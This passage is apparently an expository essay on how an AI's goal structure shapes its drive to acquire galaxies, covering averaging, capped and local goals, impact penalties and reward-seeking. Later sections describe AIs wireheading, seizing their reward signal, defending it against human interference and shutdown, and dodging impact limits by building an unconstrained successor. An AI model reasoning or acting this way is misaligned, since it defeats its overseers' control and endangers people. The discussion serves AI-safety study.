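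A goal can avoid this dependence on the past by averaging within each period and adding up the averages. According to *Egyptians Aliens and Okies Against the Sum of Averages*, economists often do this when they model climate policy, partly out of convenience and tradition. The paper argues against the approach as an account of what makes populations better. If there were no other paperclips around, an AI with such a goal could do as well with one paperclip as with 10⁵⁰ in any given year. It would gain from making its paperclip last longer, and would want galaxies only to the extent that they helped with that.

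### What other populations do to an average

Most of the work on backgrounds concerns people and animals. Average utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is better when average wellbeing is higher. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) compares it with additive views, on which a world's value is the sum of what each life contributes.

In their illustration, 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them at 1 and create some number of new people at 1.5. Total utilitarianism favors creating the new people if there are enough of them. Average utilitarianism favors raising the existing people, however many new ones we could create, because creating them would leave the average below 1.5.

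But this assumes that nobody else exists. Suppose there are also 4 billion beings with a wellbeing of 0, whom neither option affects. Raising the existing people to 2 now gives an average of 1.43, while creating a trillion new people gives 1.49, so the average utilitarian should switch to creating the new people.

Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this. When the background population is large enough and its average wellbeing is c, average utilitarianism ranks populations the same way as a critical-level view that adds up each life's wellbeing minus c. They also show that the two views come to agree on how much better one population is than another, which matters for gambles. The result extends to variable-value views, which multiply average wellbeing by a function that levels off as the population grows. Several egalitarian views similarly converge with additive views that give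 extra weight to the badly off.

To estimate the size of the real background, they assume that at least 10¹¹ mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, and that at least a tenth of them died each year. That gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals over 66 million years. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰.

They then ask what the present generation should sacrifice to make a catastrophe less likely. In their example, 10 billion people now have a wellbeing of 1, and avoiding the catastrophe would allow 10¹⁷ future people to exist with a wellbeing of 2. The background population has an average wellbeing of 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 50%.

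| Background population | Wellbeing each present person should give up to cut the risk by one in a billion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Any size, on the matching critical-level view | 0.02 |

In the second row, the background population is much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the future one. Avoiding the catastrophe is about 2,000 times as important as it would be with no background population, but making the future population ten times larger would hardly change that importance. For the average utilitarian, the importance of avoiding the catastrophe is proportional to the size of the future population only in the third row.

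Past animals cannot have that effect on the scale of galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each, which makes 5 × 10²⁰ negligible. An average utilitarian AI would value galaxies in proportion to their number only if enormous populations existed elsewhere. The universe has room for them, since it is at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach. If life has arisen in many places, we should expect at least 99% of it to be permanently out of reach. But Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilisations entirely speculative.

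They can say even less about c. If the background consists mainly of small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, and nearly any happy life would raise it. If it consists mainly of advanced civilisations, the average could be very high or very low. An average utilitarian AI could therefore be unsure whether another galaxy of happy lives would add any value, let alone how much.

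### Ways to shrink the background

Some readers of Tarsney and Thomas's work suggested that simple animals should count for less than one each. If a mouse counts for a fiftieth, and mice are typical mammals, the background population of past mammals shrinks to about 10¹⁶. Weighting by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. These discounts greatly affect choices about life on Earth but have very little effect on choices about galaxies, because past mammals are too few to matter at that scale even without a discount.

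A more radical proposal is to average only over the future the agent can affect. This would exclude past animals and distant aliens from the average, so an AI alone in the reachable universe would be satisfied with a single excellent life. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it is hard to see why improving the average in the future one can affect should count in favor of an act that makes the world as a whole worse.

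They also show that it puts decision-makers in conflict with each other. Suppose two decision-makers each try to maximise average wellbeing over their own future. The earlier one must create either a person at wellbeing 0, who will be gone before the later one chooses, or a person at −1, who will still be there. The later one can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the earlier one creates the person at 0, the later one prefers the single person at 6, which gives the earlier one an average of 3. If the earlier one creates the person at −1, the later one prefers three people at 5, which gives the earlier one an average of 3.5. So the earlier one creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

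An AI that expanded for billions of years would face the same conflict with its later self unless it could bind itself to a plan.

Keeping the full background also has awkward results. If the background average is zero, average utilitarianism can favor adding a huge number of lives barely worth living over a smaller number of excellent ones. If the background average is positive, it can favor adding a few miserable lives over adding many mildly happy ones. Tarsney and Thomas find these conclusions nearly as counterintuitive as those average utilitarianism is meant to avoid.

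Others could also exploit average utilitarianism. Suppose the Milky Way is full of average utilitarians and the Andromeda galaxy is full of total utilitarians. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives and send proof to the average utilitarians, who would then have to act like total utilitarians. Similarly, someone who wanted a quality-averaging AI to fill galaxies with paperclips could first make a vast number of bad paperclips. Tarsney and Thomas don't give this objection much weight, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

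### Ceilings on the value of the whole universe

Backgrounds also matter for goals about counts, if the count includes what others have made and the utility function is curved. An AI with logarithmic utility might value only its own paperclips, or it might value all paperclips. In the second case its utility is ln(B + g), where B is the background, measured as the number of galaxies needed to make the background paperclips.

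Forethought uses this idea to argue that an upper limit on value often makes no practical difference. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, then everything that starts from Earth changes the total only slightly. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so a view with a universe-wide limit would in practice be linear in resources.

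How short the piece has to be depends on the curve. The table shows how much value the last of 20 billion galaxies adds if the first adds one unit.

| Background, in galaxies | ln(B + g) | −1/(B + g) | 1 − e^(−(B + g)/k), with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | a decimal point followed by more than 8 billion zeros |
| 20 billion | 0.5 | 0.25 | the same |
| 2 trillion | 0.99 | 0.98 | the same |

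The first two functions behave as Forethought expects. With a background of 2 trillion galaxies, a logarithmic AI would need a guarantee of at least 9.98 billion galaxies to give up an even chance of getting all 20 billion or none. With a background of one galaxy, it would accept a guarantee of about 141,000.

The third function doesn't straighten, because it has constant absolute risk aversion. Adding a background leaves the AI's choices unchanged, just as adding to its wealth would. According to Forethought, only risk-neutral agents and agents with this kind of risk aversion make the same choices whatever independent background risk they face.

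The outcome therefore depends on whether the AI's contribution is small compared with the scale on which the curve bends. That scale grows with the total for the logarithm but stays at k for the exponential curve, with or without aliens. A hard cap can fail in a simpler way, because the target may already be met. An AI that wants at least 32 paperclips to exist, no matter who makes them, has no need to make any if 32 already exist.

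Forethought's claim therefore holds for many kinds of ceiling, but not all. It also requires a large background of whatever the goal counts. Alien civilisations probably contain beings whose lives matter morally, so a moral view may well have a large background, but they may not contain paperclips. If nearly all the paperclips in the universe are on Earth, the curve of a logarithmic AI that counts them all would bend as sharply as if it counted only its own.

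A large background also makes the utility curve flatter as well as straighter. Acquiring all 20 billion galaxies adds 23.7 units to a logarithmic AI's utility if the background is one galaxy, but only 0.01 if it is 2 trillion. An AI that cared only about paperclips would expand in either case if it gave up nothing by doing so. But if it also assigned 0.1 units to leaving other galaxies untouched, it would take them all in the nearly empty universe and none in the crowded one.

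### Counting only the agent's own difference

The background doesn't affect a goal whose curve applies only to the difference the agent makes. Forethought compares our part of the universe to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, only what we do inside our bubble matters, however many other bubbles there are. If such a goal has a low enough ceiling, an agent can nearly reach that ceiling with a small part of the reachable universe.

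The difference has to be measured against a baseline. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) considers two ways to measure it. One is to count what the agent directly causes. In the paper's example, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning, but there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves a life. An AI with this attitude would race to galaxies that another paperclip maker was about to use just as well.

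The other way compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. On this measure, the AI gains nothing by getting there first. But the comparison requires a definition of doing nothing, which Greaves and colleagues grant only for the sake of argument. For an AI already running thousands of factories, doing nothing could mean switching them off or leaving them on.

Even with a clear baseline, a view that combines difference-making with risk aversion can prefer an option that is worse by the standard of stochastic dominance, as MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*. One option stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching each level of total value is at least as high, and higher for some levels.

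Suppose others will make no paperclips if a fair coin lands heads and 10 galaxies' worth if it lands tails. An AI can choose a safe plan that adds 4 galaxies' worth either way, or a risky plan that adds 15 on heads and nothing on tails. If its utility is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the number of galaxies' worth it adds, the safe plan has an expected utility of 0.98 and the risky plan 0.50. So it chooses the safe plan, and the universe ends up with 4 galaxies' worth of paperclips on heads or 14 on tails. The risky plan would have given 15 on heads or 10 on tails, which is better for anyone who wants paperclips to exist.

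If the AI applied the same formula to the total, it would choose the risky plan. The two versions differ here because the same coin flip determines both the background and the outcome of the AI's gamble. They agree when the background is independent of the AI's gambles.

Greaves and colleagues also argue that a group of such agents can end up with less of what they all want. Suppose two AIs can each either make one galaxy of paperclips for certain or bet on the same coin flip. The first makes three galaxies' worth on heads, the second makes three on tails, and each makes nothing otherwise. With the same utility function as before, the sure galaxy is worth 0.63 to each AI and the bet 0.48, so both decline to bet. Together they make two galaxies of paperclips, but if both had bet, they would have made three however the coin landed.

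Forethought raises a different problem with a low ceiling on value. Suppose the value of good things levels off after about one solar system's worth, and bad things have a separate curve of the same shape. A civilisation that filled all 10²² stars and used one part in 10²² of its resources badly would have a solar system's worth of bad things, enough to cancel more than half of the value it could have had. Adding more galaxies would then reduce the total value, because each would add a little more bad and almost no more good.

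The agent could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve, which would let it use extra galaxies to make up for its mistakes. But then, if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by good things elsewhere, adding a single happy solar system would make the future near-perfect.

These are objections to difference-making as a moral view. Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences can't express benevolence, and they leave open whether other motives might justify them. An AI need not be benevolent. The utility function that Forethought recommends for AI depends only on the AI's own wealth, not on what others have. An AI trained to have this utility function might see nothing wrong with leaving the universe with fewer paperclips than it could have had.

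### When the agent doesn't know what else exists

Tarsney and Thomas's result applies to gambles if a large enough background is certain to exist. They leave open what happens when the background is uncertain, and that uncertainty can completely change the answer.

Take a logarithmic AI that counts everyone's paperclips. It thinks there is a probability p that the background is one galaxy's worth, and otherwise it is 2 trillion. The value of another galaxy is then about

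p/(1 + g) + (1 − p)/(2 × 10¹² + g)

With p at 1%, the first term is larger than the second until the AI has about 20 billion galaxies. An AI that is 99% sure the universe is full of paperclips should therefore act almost as though the universe were empty, because its own galaxies would make the most difference if it were. For the second term to dominate from the start, p would have to be below about one in a trillion. So for this kind of goal, Forethought's argument requires far more confidence in a crowded universe than anyone's evidence about aliens supports.

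By contrast, an AI that cares about the average quality of paperclips should act mainly on the possibility that the universe already contains a vast number of poor ones. If there are no other paperclips, the AI can do as well as possible by making one superb paperclip, and more galaxies add nothing. If there are vast numbers of poor ones, every galaxy helps by a small and nearly constant amount. Once the AI has made its first superb paperclip, only this second case gives it a direct reason to expand. Even a 1% chance of that case makes every galaxy worth something, though only a hundredth as much as if the AI were sure. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants a large share against rivals, if it counts distant civilisations as rivals.

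Some of those civilisations might contain AIs very like it. If each AI thinks its own contribution is too small to matter, they might all stay at home and leave a large part of the universe unused. An AI that regards its decision as also settling what its counterparts decide should consider how much value they would all add together, rather than treat what happens in their galaxies as independent of its choice. Over that larger range of value, its utility function could be strongly curved again.

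Background does not matter in this way to a linear AI, but in a large universe the AI might have a better use for its galaxies. MacAskill suggests that a total utilitarian might aim to trade with distant civilisations it can never contact, with each side doing what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. It would start with the most valuable partners, so each further batch of resources would achieve less. The same could be true if it sought ways to create infinite value. MacAskill thinks it is not obvious that returns would diminish much, because an agent that could create infinite value might still want as much of it as possible.

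An AI could try to reduce its uncertainty by looking for other civilisations before launching any probes. A million years of searching would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range. But by Tarsney and Thomas's figures, at least 87% of the universe is unobservable from Earth, so even a thorough search would leave most of the possible background population unknown.

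## Goals about one place, such as the Earth

An AI that cares only about what happens on Earth is indifferent between two futures that are the same on Earth, even if one has 20 billion galaxies full of paperclips and the other has none. Other galaxies therefore have no direct value to it, whether its utility is linear, logarithmic or capped in what it counts on Earth.

If an AI's goal is about the Earth, the region it covers has to move with the planet. The Earth travels its own diameter around the Sun in about seven minutes, so a goal about the volume of space the Earth occupies now would soon be about empty space. But a goal that follows the planet allows the AI to move the Earth.

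### Why such an AI might still leave home

Bostrom argues that an AI whose goals concern only one place, such as the Earth, would still have reasons to acquire cosmic resources. It could use them to build computers that work out better ways of using its home region, and to build ever stronger defences around that region. If sending probes took few resources, the AI might never stop acquiring more.

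Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, replies that the returns fall to exactly zero for galaxies too far away to send anything back. How many galaxies that leaves depends on the speed of expansion. Olson treats the distance that light leaving today can cover, 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. Sending a probe to a galaxy at distance R, at a fraction v of light speed, uses up R/v of the budget, and a signal home uses up another R. The most distant colony that can still signal home is therefore at

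R = 16.6 × v/(1 + v) billion light years

The last column of the table applies this to Ord's estimate of 17.5 billion reachable galaxies.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Most distant colony that can signal home, in billions of light years | Share of all settled galaxies that can signal home | Number of such galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 75% | 13 million |
| 50% | 5.5 | 30% | 650 million |
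| 80% | 7.4 | 17% | 1.5 billion |
| nearly 100% | 8.3 | 12.5% | 2.2 billion |

Olson concludes that up to seven eighths of the volume an AI could settle would be worthless to an AI with a purely local goal. Such an AI would presumably stop expanding at the edge of the useful region. Expansion would continue past that point only if each colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, as it might if its goals had drifted.

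That still leaves around 2 billion galaxies that could be of some use. How much use depends on what the AI wants them for.

### Computing better plans

Better plans can add at most the difference in utility between the Earth's current state and the best state physics allows. If the Earth already provides 99.9999% of that maximum utility, even a perfect plan can add at most one millionth of the maximum.

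How fast extra computing closes the gap depends on the problem. If the AI has to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each further choice doubles the work. Having 2 billion times as much computing then lets it consider only 31 more choices, while the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If the AI instead estimates the effects of its plans by running random simulations, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the same increase in computing divides the error by about 45,000.

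Small errors matter very little near the best arrangement. At the top of a smooth curve, halving the distance from the peak cuts the loss to a quarter. Suppose the computers in one galaxy can set some quantity on Earth to within a millionth of its ideal value, and the remaining error lowers the AI's utility by 10⁻¹² units. If N galaxies run simulations, the loss is 10⁻¹²/N. The second galaxy recovers half of the original loss, and the billionth adds only about 10⁻³⁰ units.

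Distance makes remote computers even less useful. By Olson's figures, the Milky Way and the nearest large galaxy outside our Local Group could exchange about 2,770 messages before the expansion of the universe permanently ended contact. For the Perseus-Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the number is about 70. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that such delays matter less when a computation splits into parts that can run separately. Testing plans for the Earth might split up well, but managing the Earth from day to day would not.

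The advice could also arrive too late. The Sun has about 5 billion years left as an ordinary star. A probe that left now at nearly light speed could travel up to 2.5 billion light years and still send back an answer in that time, so at most about 60 million galaxies could contribute. The AI could wait for answers from more distant galaxies only if it had found another way to keep the Earth as it wanted it.

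The need for computing power gives an AI with a local goal some reason to expand, but little reason to go beyond the first few galaxies. An AI that kept doubting whether it had found the best plan might still want more resources, for the same reasons as an AI that endlessly recounts its paperclips.

### Defending the Earth

Some dangers to the Earth are natural, such as asteroids, exploding stars and the ageing of the Sun. An AI could deal with all of these from within the Milky Way.

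Other threats could begin on Earth. *But why would the AI kill us* argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first. Defenses in other galaxies would not prevent this.

A ring of distant outposts is useful mainly against rivals from outside. If an attacker passes an outpost d light years from Earth at a fraction v of light speed, and the outpost immediately sends a warning, the warning reaches Earth d × (1/v − 1) years before the attacker. An outpost a million light years away would give a million years' notice of an attacker at half of light speed, but only about 10,000 years' notice at 99% of light speed, and no notice of an attack with beams of light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the AI would need a thousand times as many galaxies to get ten times as much warning.

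The AI gains nothing by guarding galaxies beyond Olson's limit, because by the time a probe arrived, no attacker could travel from there to the Earth. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the accelerating expansion keeps widening the gaps between groups of galaxies, which a civilisation afraid of invasion might welcome. Eventually, any attack on the Earth would have to come from within the Local Group.

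The outposts would protect the Earth only if rivals existed. The AI could not rule rivals out, and Sandberg and colleagues call staying at home risky because expansive civilisations may exist. But looking for rivals takes far fewer resources than harvesting galaxies, because a small station in each galaxy could watch for emerging civilisations and leave nearly all the stars alone. The AI would need to turn galaxies into weapons only if it expected an opponent that had done the same. An arms race could then make each further galaxy valuable for as long as the opponent kept growing.

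This makes defence a stronger motive than computing, but a less certain one. It depends on whether rivals exist, whether distance helps against them, and whether expansion would provoke them.

### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a result about agents that are indifferent to part of the universe. They had in mind an agent that doesn't care about the region where people live. Tipler and others had claimed that powerful AI would leave people alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. The same mathematics applies to the reverse case, an AI that cares only about the Earth and is indifferent to every other galaxy.

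The universe in the model has n regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are available there. Each action changes the state of its region, and may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources that the agent doesn't assign carry over to the next step. When the agent halts, its utility is

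U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent picks whichever feasible strategy leads to the highest total.

For an agent indifferent to region i, let u be the most utility it could get from all the other regions without any resources from i. The main theorem says that every optimal strategy takes resources from region i if three conditions hold:

- The agent can extract resources there without losing what it puts in, and without diverting anything that its plans elsewhere need.
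- The extracted resources arrive in time to supply some plan for the other regions.
- That plan yields more utility than u.

Another theorem covers an agent that does care about region i. The agent still takes resources from there if the plan's utility exceeds u by more than the largest difference the state of region i could make to the agent's utility.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to switch a 0 to a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

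Suppose there are two regions. The Earth has four 1s and six 0s, and each 1 there is worth one unit of utility. A galaxy has eight bits that the agent doesn't care about. Using only the Earth, the agent can burn three of the 0s for the energy to switch the other three to 1s, which leaves it with seven 1s. If it burns six bits in the galaxy instead, it can switch all six 0s and have ten. Every optimal strategy therefore takes something from the galaxy. This would remain true if the galaxy's state could change the agent's utility by up to two units, since burning the galaxy's bits gains it three units on Earth.

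The seventh and eighth bits in the galaxy add no utility, because the Earth has no 0s left to switch. If there were two such galaxies, either one could supply all the energy the agent needs to reach a utility of ten. The theorem would then guarantee only that the agent takes something from the pair, not that it takes anything from either one in particular. The theorem therefore supports a first expedition much better than it supports endless expansion.

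Thorstad objects that the weights in this example come from outside the model, presumably from the AI's designers, who could give a high weight to the region where people live. The agent would then move resources into that region, which Thorstad thinks is not obviously bad. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would reply that the agent rearranges any region it cares about to suit its own values, which may differ from ours.

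The model leaves out most of what makes distant galaxies different from nearby ones. Only the final state counts, so a journey of a billion years does not lower the agent's utility. In Thorstad's restatement, by contrast, utility adds up over time, and late improvements count for less. The model also leaves out risk. Suppose an expedition to the galaxy has a probability p of provoking a rival that would destroy everything on Earth. The agent should go only if 10 × (1 − p) is more than 7, so it should accept a risk of up to 30%. If the Earth had a million bits and only one was still 0, the agent should accept a risk of at most one in a million.

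The theorem describes an agent that wants distant matter and energy to use on the region its goal concerns. Neither of Bostrom's two motives appears in the model. The agent already knows everything, so it doesn't need computers to improve its plans. Regions affect each other only through the resources the agent moves between them, so it has nothing to defend against.

### Bringing matter and energy home

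The Earth could use only a limited amount of matter. A ball of its present size would be a black hole if it held more than about 2,200 times the mass of the Sun. An AI that wanted to pack as many paperclips as possible into that volume could get enough material from a tiny part of the Milky Way.

Energy is different, because an AI can store fuel and use it later. Suppose an AI wants the Earth to stay sunlit for as long as possible, and values every year equally. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The fuel that a star like the Sun burns in 10 billion years would last about 2 × 10¹⁹ years if the AI could ration it and shine the light only on the Earth. The fuel in the Milky Way's stars would last very roughly 10³¹ years, and an equal amount from another galaxy would add the same number of years. For this AI, the returns to more fuel don't diminish until something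 other than a lack of sunlight ends the Earth. Sandberg and colleagues mention that protons may decay, though not for at least 10³⁴ years. If they decayed then, a thousand galaxies' worth of fuel would be enough.

The fuel has to reach the Earth, however. In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) proposes enclosing distant stars and using their energy to propel them home before cosmic expansion carries them out of reach. Stars of between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass are the best targets, because heavier ones burn out on the way and lighter ones accelerate too slowly. With a top speed of a tenth of light speed and perfect efficiency, this could bring in stars from as far as about 210 million light years away. Hooper estimates that the Local Group would then have several thousand times more starlight available 30 billion years from now than it would otherwise. But a sphere with a radius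 of 210 million light years contains only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies, or some 40,000 at average density.

*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) questions whether smaller stars have enough power to cover such a distance in time. It suggests that a civilisation instead move to a rich cluster of galaxies, which gravity holds together against the expansion of the universe. An AI that cares only about the Earth would have to take the Earth with it.

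Sandberg and colleagues consider a more extreme method, in which colonists turn part of each galaxy's mass into light-speed exhaust to propel the rest home. After allowing for the colonists' travel time, they find that 7.7% of the reachable mass could arrive, about 2,700 times as much as the home supercluster contains. If gas and dark matter can't power the journey, about a hundredth as much would arrive.

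An AI with a local goal can therefore value galaxies whose fuel can reach the Earth in proportion to their number, but only if the goal sets no limit on how long the Earth should last.

### Limits on what the agent may do

An AI whose goal concerns only the Earth may still go anywhere in the universe to help the Earth, because the goal limits its ends and not its means. A rule against acting beyond the Earth would instead limit its means. If an AI under this rule wanted as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, each galaxy would still be worth 10⁴⁰ paperclips to it, but the rule would forbid it to take any galaxies.

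The usual argument for expansion is that resources help an agent achieve its ends. This doesn't apply to a rule against expanding into other galaxies, because an agent doesn't need those galaxies to follow the rule. Thorstad suggests side-constraints, which rule out certain acts whatever their benefits, as one way to avoid the behavior that Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict, though such a rule is difficult to write down.

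In a famous version of the problem, due to Yudkowsky, an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that "nothing else" is very hard to define. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that every action, and every failure to act, has effects that spread through all of the future that light from it can reach. Even a lamp on Earth sends some light into space. A rule against affecting anything beyond the Earth would therefore forbid everything, so a usable rule has to separate effects that matter from effects that don't.

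The mass that an action displaces would be a poor measure of its impact. In an example that Naiff and Goel discuss, an AI realises that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and penalising the AI for changing them. The choice of measurements would matter a great deal for a rule about space. From Earth, a galaxy a billion light years away would look untouched for a billion years after an AI began to dismantle it, and galaxies beyond Olson's limit would look untouched forever. A rule that covered only effects over the next million years would also miss the harvest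 of Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away.

A penalty is weaker than a ban. Armstrong and Levinstein give their AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u is its ordinary goal, R is the size of its impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They require u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise the AI might accept the penalty and have a large impact anyway. For example, if leaving the Earth reduced a linear paperclip AI's utility by as much as a billion galaxies would add, it would still leave to gain 20 billion galaxies.

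The rule also needs a baseline, meaning a description of the world in which the AI has had no impact. Naiff and Goel review three. One is the world as it was when the AI started. This baseline gives the AI a reason to undo changes that people make, so it might stop them from settling Mars. Another is the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. This one gives the AI a reason to reverse its own past actions, so it might send a probe to destroy one it launched earlier.

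The third baseline is the world as it would be if the AI did nothing from now on. This works badly for any task that is dangerous to interrupt. A self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash, so it would be comparing its other options with a crash. This baseline also gives the AI no reason to correct past mistakes. Once a self-copying probe is on its way, the baseline includes the galaxies it will convert, so letting it continue doesn't count as a change.

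Finally, a rule about what the agent does may not bind other agents that it builds. Naiff and Goel report that an AI can get around a limit on increasing its own power by creating a second AI that it doesn't control. Without leaving the Earth, a paperclip AI could build a successor with the same goal and no such rule, and the successor could take all the galaxies. To prevent this, the rule has to cover the consequences of the AI's actions as well as the actions. But it can't cover every consequence, or it would again forbid the lamp. Armstrong and Levinstein would count only effects that the AI can predict. That would forbid building the successor, but an AI that published a good design for a probe might be unable to predict whether anyone would launch it.

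## Goals about the agent itself, and goals limited in time

An AI that wants to protect the Earth can leave the job to any machine with the same goal. This doesn't work for an AI that wants to protect itself, because a second machine built with the goal "protect myself" will protect itself, not the first AI. Philosophers call words such as "me", "here" and "now" indexicals, since what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. An indexical goal contains such a word, as in "my survival", "my reward" or "my computation".

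Bostrom points out that an AI need not value its own survival for its own sake. The goal of still running in a thousand years is capped, so galaxies could only improve an AI's chances of achieving it. An AI that aims to run for as many years as possible could also use galaxies as fuel, but it wouldn't need many. A computer that draws a gigawatt uses less than a hundred-millionth of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The fuel in the Milky Way's stars could light the Earth for very roughly 10³¹ years, or run this computer for about 10³⁹ years. If protons decay before then, the AI will never need a second galaxy's fuel.

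An AI that wants to compute as much as possible would burn fuel faster and could use every galaxy, provided it counts the computers there as part of itself.

### Three ways to want reward

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward and learns to choose actions that increase it. A capable system might come to want the number itself and take control of whatever produces it. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The number of galaxies such an AI could use depends on exactly what it wants.

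Suppose first that the reward can't exceed 1, and the AI wants to maximise the chance that the reward stays at 1. Once the AI controls the reward signal, it is in much the same position as the AI that endlessly recounts its paperclips.

An AI might instead add up its rewards over an endless future. If it has a constant yearly risk h of losing the signal for good, it can expect about 1/h years of reward, so halving the risk doubles the expected total. In the earlier example of checking, 2 billion galaxies cut the chance of failure by a factor of about 630, which added only a billionth to the value of 32 paperclips. The same cut in a yearly risk would multiply this AI's expected total by about 630. If the risk were inversely proportional to the number of galaxies, each galaxy would add as much expected reward as the first. An AI whose reward is strictly limited at every moment can therefore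 still have a goal that is nearly linear in resources.

The third possibility is that the AI wants to store the largest number it can. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* describes a machine that converts all the matter in the universe into memory for an ever larger number. This is another example of the exponential agent, because a second galaxy of memory would let it square the largest number that the first could hold.

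| What the AI wants | What another galaxy adds | How the gain changes with more galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| A signal of at most 1 to stay at 1 | A slightly better chance of keeping it | Shrinks towards zero |
| The largest total of such signals over time | More years of reward, through fuel and protection | Depends on how fast the risk falls |
| The largest stored number | Room for more digits | Grows enormously |

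Whether the third goal gives the AI a reason to acquire more memory depends on how the number is stored. An ordinary 64-bit register can't hold a whole number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the AI wants that particular register to hold the highest possible number, extra memory is useless once the register reaches its maximum, but if it wants the largest number in any format, it needs more memory. It might also matter whether any machine has to be able to read the whole number, since digits stored in the most distant galaxies could never be sent back.

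*why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests giving an AI rewards of only zero or one, so that a universe full of memory would be worthless to it. The AI could still want to seize control of its reward to improve its odds of getting a one, but not if doing so were too dangerous.

An AI might also wirehead so thoroughly that it stops wanting anything. Yampolskiy retells a story about Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could edit its own rules. One night it began rating the avoidance of errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. If an AI changed its program so that every plan received the maximum score, it would have no reason to prefer taking a galaxy to leaving one alone. But an AI that compares plans by its current goal may foresee this and secure its reward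 first.

### The fortress around the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeker would probably want all the energy it could get. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, retells their example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward.

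The AI's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so it starts trying to control what the camera sees. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so people would have to compete with it for all the energy on Earth.

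Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The AI is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of an experiment.
3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly confident that reward comes from the box.
4. It can run the experiment without giving up much reward.
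5. Some course of action open to it would give it control of the world, and so of its reward.
6. It can beat weaker opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a planet with a computer on it. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.

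One of the podcast's hosts asked why the AI wouldn't just edit its own memory, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the AI would have to do both, because if it only edited its memory, people could switch it off the next day.

Alex Turner raises a more basic objection, arguing that trained systems do not aim at reward. On this view, reward is part of the process that selects a system, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the system may never learn that the process exists. Evolution similarly selected humans for leaving descendants, yet many of us have little interest in doing so.

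Cohen answers that some tasks require a system to discover its goal as it goes along. A program that must master one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can tamper with whatever it observes. Cohen calls evolution a slow and fairly dumb optimiser that can learn only from what has already happened. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a system on imagined situations in advance. This reply seems good for systems that keep learning new goals from feedback, but it is less convincing for a system that has learned one job well and no longer observes any score.

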